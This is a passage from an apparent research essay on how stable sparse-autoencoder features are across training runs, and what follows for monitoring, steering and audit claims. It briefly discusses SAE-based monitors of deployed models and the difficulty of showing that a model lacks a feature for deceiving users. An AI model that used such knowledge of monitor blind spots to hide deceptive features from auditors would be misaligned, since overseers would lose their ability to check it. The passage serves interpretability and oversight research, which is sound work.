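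Lim and colleagues also excluded the hardest cases from the test, the features that matched in only one of the two other runs. A feature with a true reappearance probability of 0.6 would have a 48% chance of being excluded and a 36% chance of being labeled stable. Some of the labels are therefore wrong, and a high AUROC doesn't show that the classifier can identify features of intermediate stability. The classifier only ranks features, so its output can't replace the probability beside each feature. Researchers could still use the ranking to choose which features to check in further runs.

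### Objections and replies

Even with this kind of screening, a family of 20 SAEs takes about 20 times as much SAE training as a single one. Some of the other work doesn't grow with the number of SAEs. If every SAE trains on the same activations in the same order, the language model has to compute them only once. The drawback is that a shared order probably makes features easier to match, as Lim and colleagues note. Researchers also need to label only one dictionary if they use the others just for checks, and an organisation that publishes SAEs could train a family once for everyone. A small exploratory study may still not have enough compute to train a family, and it would be reasonable to report its results as coming from a single run.

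A family of dictionaries also makes it harder to share a vocabulary. Two teams can't easily compare findings about a feature if each has its own version of it, and a monitoring system can't flag a feature that changes whenever someone retrains the SAE. Researchers can still agree on a reference dictionary by convention, even if it isn't the correct one, and use the rest of the family to find out which of its features to rely on.

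Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, prefer to build the vocabulary into the language model. They argue that even a faithful explanation describes just one arbitrary member of a Rashomon set. The members of this set are different networks that fit the training data about equally well, not different descriptions of one network. Their model, Steerling-8B, learns to pass information through a library of more than 33,000 named concepts, though some information also passes through a part of the model that has no named concepts. Building in named concepts removes the need to match them across SAE runs, but it doesn't help with existing models.

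Keeping only what all the dictionaries share would discard many rare features. A feature that each run finds with probability 0.3 has a 0.2% chance of appearing in all five runs, but an 83% chance of appearing in at least one. Anyone searching for rare behaviour should therefore look through all the features in the family, not just the shared ones. This will also turn up more artefacts, so each candidate needs a test on the model itself, such as checking whether removing the feature changes the behaviour.

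Errors that every dictionary shares are harder to deal with. In one of the synthetic tests described earlier, an SAE with too few active features had a much lower reconstruction error than the true dictionary under the same limit. The true dictionary would enter the Rashomon set only if the margin were at least 79%. A family of the best-fitting SAEs would therefore leave out the true dictionary, and every member might contain the same mixtures of features.

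Training with more seeds won't correct an error that all the dictionaries share. Varying the number of active features, the dictionary size, the training text and the SAE design makes a shared error less likely, although all the dictionaries would still be based on the assumption that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. Agreement across dictionaries that differ in these ways is better evidence than agreement across seeds, but tests on the network itself are still necessary.

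### What different uses require

A system that monitors a deployed model needs a fixed dictionary, because its alarm thresholds and past records refer to particular features. It also needs a fixed encoder, since retraining can change the codes, as Nelson and colleagues warn. The features don't have to recur in other runs if the monitor reliably catches the behaviour in realistic tests. A high PW-MCC doesn't make up for missing too many cases.

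The same goes for steering, which a developer can judge by the model's answers. Keeping the same control after replacing the SAE is harder. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* suggests screening matched features by how closely their effects agree at the edited layer, then comparing how those that pass affect the output.

Researchers should also use a fixed dictionary when comparing a model before and after further training. If they trained a new SAE for each version, they would have difficulty telling changes in the model from differences between SAE training runs. But before making a general claim about what the further training changed, they should repeat the comparison with another dictionary from the family.

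Claims about how a network works need to hold across dictionaries. To support a claim that one feature is a unit of the network, the feature needs a high reappearance probability with a narrow interval, and its matches in other dictionaries need to have the same effect on the output. A claim about a circuit should still hold when researchers search for the circuit afresh in each dictionary.

Claims of absence, such as an auditor's statement that a model has no feature for deceiving its users, are the hardest for a family of dictionaries to support. If a feature has a reappearance probability of 0.3, one dictionary would miss it 70% of the time, while ten independent runs would all miss it only 3% of the time. But this calculation assumes each run has some chance of finding the feature. If the training objective causes every SAE to leave it out, ten dictionaries provide no more evidence of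 its absence than one.
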